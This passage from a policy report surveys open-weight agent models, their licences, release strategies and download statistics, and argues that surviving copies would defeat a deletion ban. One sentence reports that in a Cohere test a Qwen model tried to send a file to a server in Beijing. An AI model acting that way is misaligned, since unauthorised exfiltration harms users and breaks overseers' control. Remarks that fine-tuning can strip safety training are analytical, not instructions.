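The K3 licence does not restrict running the model as an agent or removing its safety training, and Moonshot AI did not reserve a right to withdraw permission from someone who keeps to the terms. Unlike the MIT licence, the K3 licence requires users to comply with applicable laws, so a person who broke a future tool-only law would also breach its terms. Moonshot AI would have little reason to enforce this requirement against its own customers, though.

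### Why the laboratories publish weights

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, argued in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr that keeping a technology closed gives only a temporary lead when the field is changing this fast. He said that DeepSeek loses little by publishing, and that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work, which makes the company more attractive to them. He called open source more of a cultural practice than a commercial one.

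Moonshot AI uses similar language in public. The K3 model card describes the release as making "frontier intelligence openly available for research, deployment, and further innovation". When it launched K3.1 Pro, the company also argued that businesses can use open models to examine and protect their own software, including old programs, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026).

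Outside observers give more weight to business reasons. Chen links the open release of K2 to a wider effort by developers to win more users for their products. Wallstreetcn, in an account republished from Tencent's own technology news service, concludes that the big open models earn little directly and that the money comes from paid access, cloud services, hardware and the developers who build on the models. Hugging Face says openness has become part of long-term competitive strategy, and notes that it suits a national policy of getting AI into industry early while China builds up its computing capacity.

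K3's licence fits the business explanation best. The free download attracts developers, and customers abroad who will not send documents to a server in China can run the model locally. The licence's condition on companies that sell access keeps large cloud companies from taking the paid market without a deal with Moonshot AI. The chip shortage probably also plays a part, since Moonshot AI does not have to serve customers who run K3 on other hardware.

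Moonshot AI has grown while giving away its best model. Its annual recurring revenue passed $100 million after K2.5, and investors valued it at $18 billion by April 2026, according to CnTechPost. By October, Mint reported, citing Bloomberg, that this revenue had passed $1 billion in August and that the valuation was about $50 billion. Openness may not have caused the growth, because the models also improved greatly over the same months and Moonshot AI cut its prices. K3.1 Pro costs a third less than K3 on the company's own service.

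### Models that the laboratories now hold back

Alibaba launched its latest flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November 2026 with 2.4 trillion parameters and kept the weights closed. Stan contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships. Qwen3-235B did have open weights, but Alibaba had sold Qwen3-Max only as a service since September 2025, so the contrast does not establish whether the weights of Qwen3.8-Max are public. Stan does describe Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as open, in a passage about a test in which, according to the AI company Cohere, the model tried to send a file to a server in Beijing.

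Alibaba still plans to release the small and medium-sized Qwen4 models one after another, according to TMTPost's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*. The release of Qwen4-35B-A3B in early December fits that plan. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that Alibaba designed the model for coding and extended agent tasks on local machines, and that it works with popular programs for running models at home. It has about one-seventieth as many parameters as Qwen4-Max. A tool-only rule could be harder to apply to the small model than to Qwen4-Max, because far more people can run it.

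Safety may be only part of the reason Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max's weights closed. The company removed training data meant to improve attack skills, which would have made releasing the weights easier to defend. It also runs a large cloud business, and publishing the weights would let rivals sell the same model. DeepSeek has linked its release policy to safety more openly. On 4 December, TechNode reported that the company had set safety conditions for releasing the weights of its most capable models. MiniMax launched its M4 flagship in the same week, but whether it will release the weights is unconfirmed.

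Moonshot AI removed cyber-related data and training environments before the extra training for K3.1 Pro, because it did not want to release an open model with its full offensive ability. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the problems, and a comparison version without the restrictions solved 90.5%. Nobody outside the company has confirmed these figures. Even if they are right, the loss would be modest, and someone with enough hardware and cyber training data could try to restore the missing skill by further training either K3.1 Pro or the original K3.

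## Which agent models have American and European developers released?

American and European companies have also published the weights of models trained for agent work. Through 2025 and the first half of 2026, most of these were much smaller than the leading Chinese models, but between July and December 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, Meta and Amazon each released one with more than 800 billion parameters. The table has the same columns as the table of Chinese releases, and a dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

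| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Licence | Weights published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | April 2025 | 400 billion | 17 billion | Meta's own | Yes |
| Devstral (Mistral) | May 2025 | 24 billion | All | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 117 billion | 5 billion | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 21 billion | 4 billion | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
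| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Devstral 2 (Mistral) | December 2025 | 123 billion | All | Modified MIT | Yes |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (Nvidia) | December 2025 | About 30 billion | About 3 billion | Nvidia's own | Yes |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | By June 2026 | 561 billion | — | — | Yes |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines Lab) | July 2026 | 952 or 975 billion | 41 billion | — | Yes |
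| Laguna S 2.1 (Poolside) | By August 2026 | 118 billion | 8 billion | OpenMDW | Yes |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | August 2026 | 30 billion | — | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (Nvidia) | August 2026 | About 30 billion | — | — | Yes |
| Reflection's models | 2026 | — | — | — | Yes |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | October 2026 | — | — | None | No |
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | October 2026 | 816 billion | 42 billion | — | Yes |
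| Mistral Large 4 | By October 2026 | About 1 trillion | — | — | Unconfirmed |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | Amazon's own | Yes |

### From Llama 4 to Nemotron 3

Meta's Llama was the best-known open-weight family before DeepSeek R1. In April 2025 Meta published two Llama 4 models and promoted their handling of images and very long inputs. The models could format tool calls, but Meta described no training in sandboxes like those Moonshot AI later used for Kimi K2. Llama 4 is therefore closer to a chat model with function calling than to a model trained as an agent.

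Many developers were disappointed with Llama 4. Meta had earned a high place on LMArena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers, by entering an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version it published ranked much lower. A year later, Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described the response to the Llama family as "middling", both among users and on independent rankings.

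In May 2025 the French company Mistral AI released Devstral, a model built for agent work. Mistral and All Hands AI, which makes the coding harness OpenHands, trained it to repair real faults reported on GitHub. Devstral had only 24 billion parameters, and by Mistral's own measurements it solved 46.8% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified. Devstral 2, a larger model released that December, solved 72.2%, close to what DeepSeek-V3.2 scored that month with more than five times as many parameters.

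On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. It trained them to use tools, with reinforcement learning and methods from its closed reasoning models. Users can choose low, medium or high reasoning effort, which trades speed against accuracy. Amazon, which sold access to both models on its cloud service, recommended them for agentic workflows, coding and scientific analysis.

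OpenAI quantised most of the weights to about four bits before publishing them, so the larger model fits on one data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller one needs about 16 gigabytes. OpenAI released the larger model only after testing how dangerous it could become if someone fine-tuned it for harm. The models also found users, and in January 2026 the newsletter Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* (2026) pointed to the strength of gpt-oss as a sign of an opening for American developers, though it judged that no rival could overtake Qwen in overall adoption that year.

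Nvidia announced its Nemotron 3 family for agent systems in December 2025. It trained the models with reinforcement learning in many kinds of environment and published a library of those environments, along with much of the training data. This makes Nemotron 3 unusually useful for training other models as agents. The largest version, Nemotron 3 Ultra, has 561 billion parameters. In August 2026, Nvidia added Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a small model for agents on local machines, according to Wallstreetcn. Nvidia also released free software with it that chooses among several models for each task based on cost, speed and ability.

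### The larger releases of 2026

Thinking Machines Lab, an American company founded in February 2025, released Inkling in July. It takes text, images and audio as input and produces text. Hugging Face counts 952 billion parameters, while Assodigitale's *Laguna S2.1, Inkling e Kimi K3 rilanciano i modelli open* (2026) gives 975 billion and mentions a smaller version with 276 billion. The company presents Inkling mainly as a starting point for customers who fine-tune models through its paid service, Tinker, so Inkling's own agent training matters less than the training those customers add.

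Poolside, which builds AI for programmers, took a narrower approach with Laguna S 2.1, which is small enough to run on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer that Nvidia sells for AI work. Interconnects praised the company for publishing all the trajectories from its evaluations, which few developers do. Outsiders can read what the model did in each test run and see how much of a score came from the harness.

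Meta released Muse Glimmer, its first open model after Llama, on 10 August 2026. Meta describes it as "built for local agents". It says an agent that manages a person's schedule, drafts replies and organises files needs deep access to private information, and running the model at home keeps that information off a company's servers. Wallstreetcn reports that Meta designed it for coding and function calling, and that quantised versions take up less than 20 gigabytes.

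Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. According to Mint (2026), Meta designed it for long jobs, complex software development and multistep reasoning, and for developers who want agents to manage workflows with little human involvement. It can take in up to a million tokens at once. Meta tried it on tasks such as editing the code of Ice Cubes, an open-source app for the social network Mastodon, and recutting video clips into a vertical format. Anyone can download the weights from Hugging Face or from the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Seven other companies sell access to the model. Meta also worked with Apple so that two linked desktop computers can run it.

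Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because outsiders can modify and run the weights themselves. It also says the model met release criteria based on Meta's Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta set those criteria itself, and fine-tuning can remove safety training, so neither step gives much assurance about modified copies. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, called Muse Spark Open "the most capable US open-weight model to date", according to the Turkish news site Anews.

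Reflection, another American start-up, launched its open models with more than 40 partners, including Amazon's cloud division and Microsoft. The models are for business use, and companies can run them on their own servers, according to PYMNTS. Their sizes, licences and any agent training remain unconfirmed.

In Europe, Mistral announced Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters. TechCentral.ie wrote in October that the company "has released" it to challenge Chinese dominance in open weights. But companies also use that word for hosted services, and there is still no confirmation that the promised weights are available to download. Mistral did publish the weights of Large 3, so publishing these would fit its past practice. For now, Large 3 and Devstral 2 are firmer evidence of which open-weight models European developers have released.

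Amazon, which had previously sold its own Nova models only through its cloud service, released Ergo on 1 December. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that Amazon designed Ergo for software engineering and for agents that automate multistep tasks, and that it works in harnesses from several companies, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Ergo scored 65.4 on FMR-Bench, Amazon's internal test of software engineering, ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro and behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the closed flagships of OpenAI and Anthropic. The test is private, so outsiders can't verify the ranking.

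Ergo's licence allows people to run, modify and redistribute it, including for profit, if they follow Amazon's acceptable use policy. It also restricts resale by companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue (ABC Money, *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model*, 2026). Moonshot AI uses the same figure in its Kimi K3 licence.

### What Meta publishes and what it keeps

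Meta changed its policy on open weights several times in 2026. It launched the first Muse Spark in April with closed weights, and The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* called it the company's first AI model without open weights. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promised at the time that the Muse family would include open models. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reported that Meta then began selling access to Muse Spark 1.1, which it trained for agentic tasks, through its first paid service for developers. In August Meta turned back towards open weights. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that the company had released Glimmer and promised the weights of the stronger Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks. Muse Spark Open arrived more than nine weeks later.

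Three days before that release, Meta announced two closed models, Muse Wonder and Wonder Full. Wang said Meta generally does not publish its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives. Zuckerberg had recently suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret, as Meta now does with its own.

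It is unclear how much capability Meta is holding back. Anews reports that Meta claims its Wonder models rival the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude, but TechCentral.ie notes that Meta published no performance figures for them. Meta's commercial motive is clearer, because a company that gives away its best model has less to sell. Alibaba made a similar choice a month later when it kept Qwen4-Max closed and published smaller Qwen4 models.

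Open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combined score, and open models held the next four. The size of the gap depends partly on what companies choose to publish, which can change quickly. Meta's flagship in April, Muse Spark, was closed, but by October anyone could download a model from the same line.

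### Why American companies returned to open weights

Competition from China is the reason that company executives and outside observers give most often. In *Two Loops*, Ngor Luong (2026), an analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a cycle in which open weights and low prices speed up the spread of Chinese models around the world, wide use helps developers improve them, and the better models attract more users. An American company that releases no open models leaves that cycle to its rivals. Wang expects open models to dominate the industry and wants the centre of their development to stay in the United States.

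Some American customers also want weights they can control without depending on a Chinese supplier. In April 2026, two committees of the House of Representatives asked Airbnb to explain its use of Chinese models, after it had used Qwen in customer service. Mozilla reports that Washington debated and declined a ban over the summer, but the uncertainty remained. According to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026), the commission recommended in November restricting new deployments of Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure and national security systems unless independent evaluators had checked the safeguards. Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's AI work, said customers worried that new rules could block Chinese models or force companies to disclose that they use them. Amazon presented Ergo as an American alternative.

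Open models also help these companies sell other things. Nvidia and its competitor AMD each published more than 200 new model repositories in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other organisation. Many are versions tuned for the companies' own chips, and Hugging Face sees them partly as demonstrations of the hardware. Amazon announced Ergo together with a new chip system that runs it at up to 2,200 tokens a second. Amazon also protects customers against copyright and patent claims over Ergo's output, but only if they rent the model from Amazon. Thinking Machines Lab earns money when customers fine-tune Inkling.

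The European Union's AI Act offers a further, smaller incentive because it exempts some open-source models from documentation duties. TechCentral.ie connects this exemption to Meta's release, but models that pose systemic risk lose it, so the benefit is doubtful for one as large and capable as Muse Spark Open.

A company can act on any of these reasons without publishing its strongest model or letting rivals resell what it does publish. American developers have attached more conditions than Chinese ones. Among models with more than 20 billion parameters, 29% of the American ones used the Apache or MIT licence, against 81% of the Chinese ones. Of the remaining American models, those with custom terms made up 41% of the American total, and those with no clearly stated licence made up 30%.

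### American models built on Chinese ones

Some American open models are based on Chinese ones. Hugging Face's survey of the first seven months of 2026 found that most American open models above 100 billion parameters were fine-tuned, quantised, converted or adapted from Chinese models, according to Wallstreetcn. Global Times' *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* reports the same finding for only "some" of those releases. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, so it had no obvious reason to understate American dependence on Chinese models.

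The difference matters less than it seems, because the four kinds of adaptation differ so much. Fine-tuning can give a model new skills. Quantising a model or converting it to another file format leaves it essentially the same, but packaged for a particular chip or program. AMD uploaded many converted versions of very large models in this period but released no original model above 100 billion parameters. Much of the American total may therefore consist of Chinese models that American chip companies have repackaged. The total shows American demand for Chinese weights, but is weak evidence of whether American developers could train their own.

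American developers can release original models with more than 100 billion parameters, though few have done so. The main ones in the survey were Inkling, the Nemotron 3 family and Trinity-Large, from the start-up Arcee AI. In five of the seven months, by Hugging Face's count, the largest original American release had fewer than 130 billion parameters. It is unclear whether Inkling is independent of Chinese work, since Global Times names it as an example of a model that builds on Chinese models or uses other material from Chinese laboratories. Using such material could mean as little as training on some text generated by a Chinese model.

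Harvey, a San Francisco company that sells AI to lawyers, built its first in-house model, Harvey Tenet, by further training Kimi K3, and claims state-of-the-art results on complex legal tasks. A company can do this without any relationship with Kimi's Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, unless it sells access on a large scale, which requires Moonshot's permission. The analysts Kevin Xu and Graham Webster warn, according to Assodigitale, that such agreements could make it easier for the American government to act against companies that work with Chinese AI firms. Models under the MIT licence, such as GLM and DeepSeek's, require no such agreement, so officials have no contract to act on.

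A ban on Chinese models would also have to define which models count as Chinese. Harvey's model has an American owner and American customers, but it gets most of its abilities from a model developed in Beijing. If the ban covered derivatives, regulators would need to find out which model each one was built on, and a company could hide this by leaving the original model out of its documentation.

### What a halt by one country would leave in circulation

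If the United States had forbidden new open-weight agent models on 2 December 2026, the day after Ergo's release, Ergo and Muse Spark Open would already have been available for download around the world. Wang had said he expected developers in China to use Muse Spark Open. Chinese companies would have continued releasing models, as Alibaba did that week with Qwen4-35B-A3B, and American companies could have kept using Kimi K3 unless a separate rule stopped them.

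A halt in Chinese releases would also have left large models available. American and European companies had by then published at least four general models with more than 500 billion parameters, and they could have continued to fine-tune the Chinese models they already held. It is less certain that the American models are good enough to replace the Chinese ones. In August, Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) judged that American releases had generally not matched Kimi K3's scale or its appeal to developers. Muse Spark Open and Ergo came later, and the claims that they compete with the best Chinese models come mainly from Meta and Amazon.

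Cutting off chip supplies is a more forceful option, since the United States could use it to slow training in other countries as well as its own. But even that has limits, since Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on Ascend 910 chips from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, according to Assodigitale.

A joint halt by both countries would have done more, because it could have kept the strongest closed models out of circulation. As of early December 2026, nobody had published the weights of GPT-6 Astra, Muse Wonder or Qwen4-Max.

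## How many copies and derivatives are in circulation?

A halt on new releases would not remove existing copies, and nobody knows how many there are. Developers don't track who has their models, and people who copy the files have no reason to report it. The best public evidence is the download count that Hugging Face publishes for each model. The counts run to billions, but they are a poor guide to the number of agent models in circulation, because downloads don't correspond one-to-one with copies and most are of models too small to finish an agent's task.

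### What a download counts

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) defines a download as any web (HTTP) request to the Hugging Face servers that hold a model's files, including requests from scripts. Hugging Face's documentation uses a narrower definition, according to Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas*, and counts only requests for certain files in each model's repository, usually a small settings file. A program that checks that file every time it starts can therefore add to the count without fetching the weights again.

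Much of this traffic is automatic. Many software projects run tests whenever a programmer changes the code, and each run may download a model from the site. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, give the example of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Its tests download OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, although hardly anyone uses it for anything else.

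Other habits make the count too low. Lambert and Brand note that a large organisation may download a model once, store it on its own servers and never return to the public version, and that cloud companies also keep their own stored copies. A month after its release, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash handled 27% of the open-model text on the hosting service OpenRouter, but its downloads had not risen to match.

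Download counts can be far higher or lower than the number of copies in circulation. For example, a start-up whose tests download a model 50 times a day would add 1,500 downloads a month while holding one copy. If a bank downloaded the same model once and installed it on 200 servers, its 200 copies would count as one download.

### What the main surveys found

Longpre and colleagues did the most to remove repeat downloads. Several of them work at Hugging Face, and they used its internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads. That left 851,000 of the 1.88 million models then on the site, with 2.2 billion downloads between them. For many comparisons they also ignored any download of a model more than a year old, because outdated software keeps loading old models for years.

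Even the corrected total is not a count of copies, because someone who loads a model from the site every working day for a month adds about 20 to it. But the correction makes a big difference. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) used uncorrected public counts and found more than 750 million downloads in 2025 for the small Qwen2.5 models alone, equal to a third of the corrected total for all 851,000 models over five years.

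Lambert and Brand followed about 1,500 general language models and left out other kinds, such as image generators. They put cumulative downloads by March 2026 at 1.15 billion for Chinese models, 723 million for American ones and 163 million for European ones. By their figures, China overtook the United States in late July 2025.

Their series uses Hugging Face's download history up to July 2025 and unfiltered counts from their own daily collection from August 2025. They removed abnormal days from the earlier data with a rule based on the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the values. For example, if the middle half of a model's days had between 1,000 and 1,400 downloads, the usual version of this rule would remove any day above 2,400, which is 2.5 times the range of 400 above the upper figure. The Chinese lead grew from 23 million to 428 million in the unfiltered data, so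 the size of the lead is less certain than which country is ahead. Longpre and colleagues also found China ahead, with 17.1% of downloads of recent models against 15.8% for the United States. Both shares are low because they credit more than half of the downloads to individual users and online groups, many of whom repackage models from the big laboratories.

Hugging Face's surveys cover the whole site. Public model repositories grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to Wallstreetcn, and 1.5% of them (about 44,000) accounted for 99.2% of downloads. Reynolds (2026) presented the autumn survey in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* on 30 November. By then the site had more than three million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). In September, software that identified itself as an AI agent created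 about one in seven new repositories of all kinds, so the growth doesn't necessarily reflect human interest.

Some figures in these surveys conflict. In its spring survey, Hugging Face (2026) wrote that the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of all downloads. Longpre and colleagues gave the same percentage for a much larger group, the 2,875 models that reached the top 200 in at least one of 265 weeks. The spring survey relies on their study in several places, so its claim about 200 models is probably a misreading. The spring survey also reported that about half of models had fewer than 200 downloads, while the summer survey reported 85.6%. Lifetime totals cannot fall, and new uploads could not explain so large a change in a few months, so the two surveys must have counted differently.

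Company claims are even harder to interpret. Alibaba announced more than three billion Qwen downloads in six months, according to Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google* (2026). Wallstreetcn cites 2.045 billion from Hugging Face's summer survey, apparently covering the first seven months of 2026. Lambert and Brand counted 942 million from November 2023 to March 2026, using a shorter list of models. None of these totals can be converted into a number of users or copies.

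### How much of the total is agent models

Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83% of downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion account for about 1%. The pattern has hardly changed, since models above 70 billion parameters received only 3% of downloads in 2026. Longpre and colleagues found that the average downloaded model in 2025 had 20.8 billion parameters but the median had 406 million. A few very large models raise the average, but the typical downloaded model is small enough to run on a laptop.

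Many of the small models are not chat models, let alone agents. The most downloaded one, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that a search program can find sentences with similar meanings. It cannot generate text, so it cannot produce a tool call. It had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026. On 9 July it accounted for 9.1% of downloads among the 3,000 most popular models, according to Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*. Of the 25 most downloaded models of 2026, 13 date from 2022, before developers trained models as agents, and none came out in 2026.

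Small models also get most of the downloads among language models. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of downloads in Lambert and Brand's list. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models of Zhipu AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot AI, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. This is partly because developers release far more small models than large ones. The spring survey allowed for this by comparing only the ten leading models in each size group, and found that the typical model of one to nine billion parameters had only about four times as many downloads as the typical model above 100 billion.

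The largest models are therefore a better place to look for copies of agent models in circulation. The table uses Lambert and Brand's figures to list the eight most downloaded models above 100 billion parameters as of 23 May 2026.

| Model | Total parameters | Downloads | Trained as an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 37.8 million | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 24.8 million | No |
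| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 20.6 million | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 16.5 million | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 16.0 million | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 11.7 million | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 671 billion | 8.8 million | Partly |
| GLM-5 (8-bit version) | 744 billion | 7.9 million | Yes |

The four agent-trained models had 73 million of the 144 million downloads, or about half. The chat and reasoning models came out up to two years earlier, so the agent share was probably still rising.

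A size limit of 100 billion parameters would miss some agents, though. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, trained for the same kinds of tool use as the larger gpt-oss model, had 68.3 million downloads by the same date, nearly as many as the four large agents together. Two small agent models from August 2026, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Meta's Muse Glimmer, had reached 2.44 million and 1.25 million downloads by late November.

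A ranking of companies by total downloads is misleading because the share that comes from large models varies widely. In 2026, models with more than 70 billion parameters made up almost all of MiniMax's downloads, 88% of Moonshot AI's, 55% of DeepSeek's and 39% of Zhipu AI's, compared with 14% of Nvidia's, 9% of Meta's and close to zero for Google. Moonshot AI had far fewer total downloads than Alibaba, but most of them were of large models that it had trained to act as agents.

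### An estimate for Kimi K2.5

Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI released early in 2026, had 11.7 million downloads after about four months. Its trillion parameters take up about 500 gigabytes at four bits each. If every download had been a complete copy, Hugging Face would have sent out almost six million terabytes. Most of the counted downloads were probably repeat checks and automated loads.

A rough estimate of the number of copies divides the downloads by the number of requests that each copy generates:

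copies ≈ D / r,

where D is the download count and r is the average number of requests per copy over the period. Nobody has published a value of r for any large model, so the table tries three assumptions.

| What produces most of the traffic | Requests per copy | Copies of Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests that load the model all day | 10,000 | About 1,200 |
| Servers that check the site about once a day | 100 | About 120,000 |
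| People who fetch the model now and then | 10 | About 1.2 million |

The last row is hard to believe because running K2.5 takes a machine with hundreds of gigabytes of memory, and few people would keep a file that large if they couldn't use it. The first row assumes that a small number of automated systems generate nearly all the traffic, which is possible for a model that many software projects need to support. Tens of thousands of copies is a reasonable guess, but it could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. All three rows also leave out copies that people made without going back to Hugging Face, so each undercounts even if its assumption is right. Corrected logs like those Longpre and colleagues used would narrow the range, but theirs end in August 2025, before K2.5 came out.

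Lambert and Brand offer another way to judge a model's popularity, which they call the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM). For a model m in size group b, t days after release,

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t),

where D is the model's downloads so far and C₁₀ is the downloads of the tenth most popular model in that size group at the same age. Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days, when the tenth-placed small model had 500,000, so its score was 4.8. Kimi K2.5 scored 1.64 after a week and 9.55 after 90 days. It was therefore spreading much faster than most models of its size, and it gained ground after the launch publicity had passed.

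The metric compares like with like, but it has the same faults as the download counts it uses. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored below 1 throughout the period that Lambert and Brand monitored. K2.5 cannot have had more than 11.7 million downloads at 90 days, so its score of 9.55 means that the tenth-placed model had at most 1.2 million. DeepSeek-V3.2 had fewer than that at the same age, in early March 2026. By 23 May it had 16 million, so more than nine-tenths of its downloads came in the previous twelve weeks. It is unlikely that enough new users acquired the hardware for a 671-billion-parameter model in that time to account for the increase. A few automated systems that began downloading it repeatedly would more easily explain the jump.

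### Counting derivatives

Counts of derivatives usually include merged and converted models as well as fine-tuned ones. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the parent model in a base_model tag, and most counts depend on that tag.

The published totals for Qwen, the most popular parent, differ widely. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives in March 2026, or more than 200,000 models when it included everything with a Qwen tag. The summer survey reported more than 150,000, with 180 to 210 new ones each day, and the autumn survey reported more than 170,000. The two surveys are consistent, because at that daily rate the total would rise by 22,000 to 26,000 between the end of July and the end of November. Alibaba claims more than 300,000. That figure may include every adaptation, compressed version and merger it could find, but the company has not published a definition.

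Lambert and Brand counted more strictly, leaving out derivatives with five or fewer downloads and re-uploads in formats for running models at home. Even so, spam distorted their figures for June 2024. By their count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while the share of Meta's Llama fell from a peak of 44% to 11%.

Uploaders choose their own tags, so the counts miss derivatives whose makers leave out the parent's name. They also miss every derivative that a company keeps private, and they include many that nobody uses. A fine-tune of a 600-million-parameter Qwen model for sorting customer reviews counts the same as a fine-tune of a large coding agent, and no published total separates them. The 170,000 Qwen derivatives show that many people can modify open models, but not that 170,000 agents are in circulation.

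A quantised version of Kimi K3 is stored in a separate repository under another person's account, so it survives if Moonshot AI deletes the original. A converted version in GGUF, a file format for running models on local machines, was on Hugging Face within days of K3's release.

People also download conversions in large numbers. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models received more than 22% of recent downloads. One of these groups, the community around LM Studio (a desktop program for running models), received 16.4%, while DeepSeek's own account received 9.6%. GGUF versions of Qwen alone receive about 39.6 million downloads a month, according to Wallstreetcn. Anyone who tried to remove a popular model from Hugging Face would therefore have to find its conversions too, and would often have only an incomplete tag to find them by.

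### Copies outside Hugging Face

Models also circulate outside Hugging Face. ModelScope, which Alibaba runs, offers many of the same models to users in China, and none of the surveys counts its downloads. Cloud companies store copies for their customers. Users can also share files through peer-to-peer programs such as BitTorrent, in which each person who downloads a file sends pieces of it to others, so there is no central server that could count the copies or be shut down. Meta's first Llama model spread this way in March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving it to approved researchers.

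Someone who gets a model from a stranger can run a short program to check that it is genuine. The program computes the file's hash, a fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file differs. If the hash matches the one that the developer or Hugging Face published, the unofficial copy is identical to the original.

Keeping a copy is also cheap. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and at four bits each they take up

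2.8 × 10¹² × 4 bits = 1.12 × 10¹³ bits = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes,

or about 1.4 terabytes. That fits on a single two-terabyte consumer drive, and even a 16-bit version would fit on one large hard disk. Copying the compressed version over a gigabit internet connection takes about three hours at full speed.

A small collection is almost as easy to store. Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Ergo, Inkling, Muse Spark Open, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b have about 8.1 trillion parameters in total. At four bits per parameter, all seven take up about 4.1 terabytes and would fit on a portable drive. Running them is much harder because it takes so much memory.

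### Why a few surviving copies are enough

A ban that ordered people to delete a model would have to reach every copy, because anyone can make more from a single remaining copy. If 1,000 people each hold one copy and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting it, ten copies remain on average. The chance that none remains is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. For a 50% chance of eliminating every copy, each holder would need a 99.93% chance of complying, or 99.9993% if there were 100,000 copies.

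The wide range in the estimate for Kimi K2.5 therefore matters little for this question, because no realistic deletion order would remove every copy, whether there are 1,200 or 120,000. The calculation also overstates how well an order would work, because the holders who most want to keep a model are the least likely to obey, and people who expect a ban can make extra copies first. A raid on a few large data centres could remove many copies at once, but not those on drives stored elsewhere.

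Most models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads, many of them automatic, and some may exist only on the site and on their maker's computer. If the maker and the site both deleted such a model, it could disappear for good. The large agent models have been copied far too widely for that. Hugging Face estimates that interest in a new model lasts about six weeks on average. The files remain on people's drives after they stop using them.

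The total number of copies still affects how easily people can get a model. When a model is on Hugging Face, a curious teenager or a busy criminal can download it within hours. If only ten copies survived, held by people who feared prosecution, a newcomer would have to find one of those people and persuade them to share it. A determined group could probably do that, but many casual users would not try.

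## Do these models run on hosted services or on users' own machines?

With hosted inference, a company runs a model on its servers and sells access to it. With self-hosting, users run the model on hardware they own or control. The difference matters for a later rule because a government can order a host to stop serving a model, but a copy on a private machine keeps running, and officials may never learn it exists.

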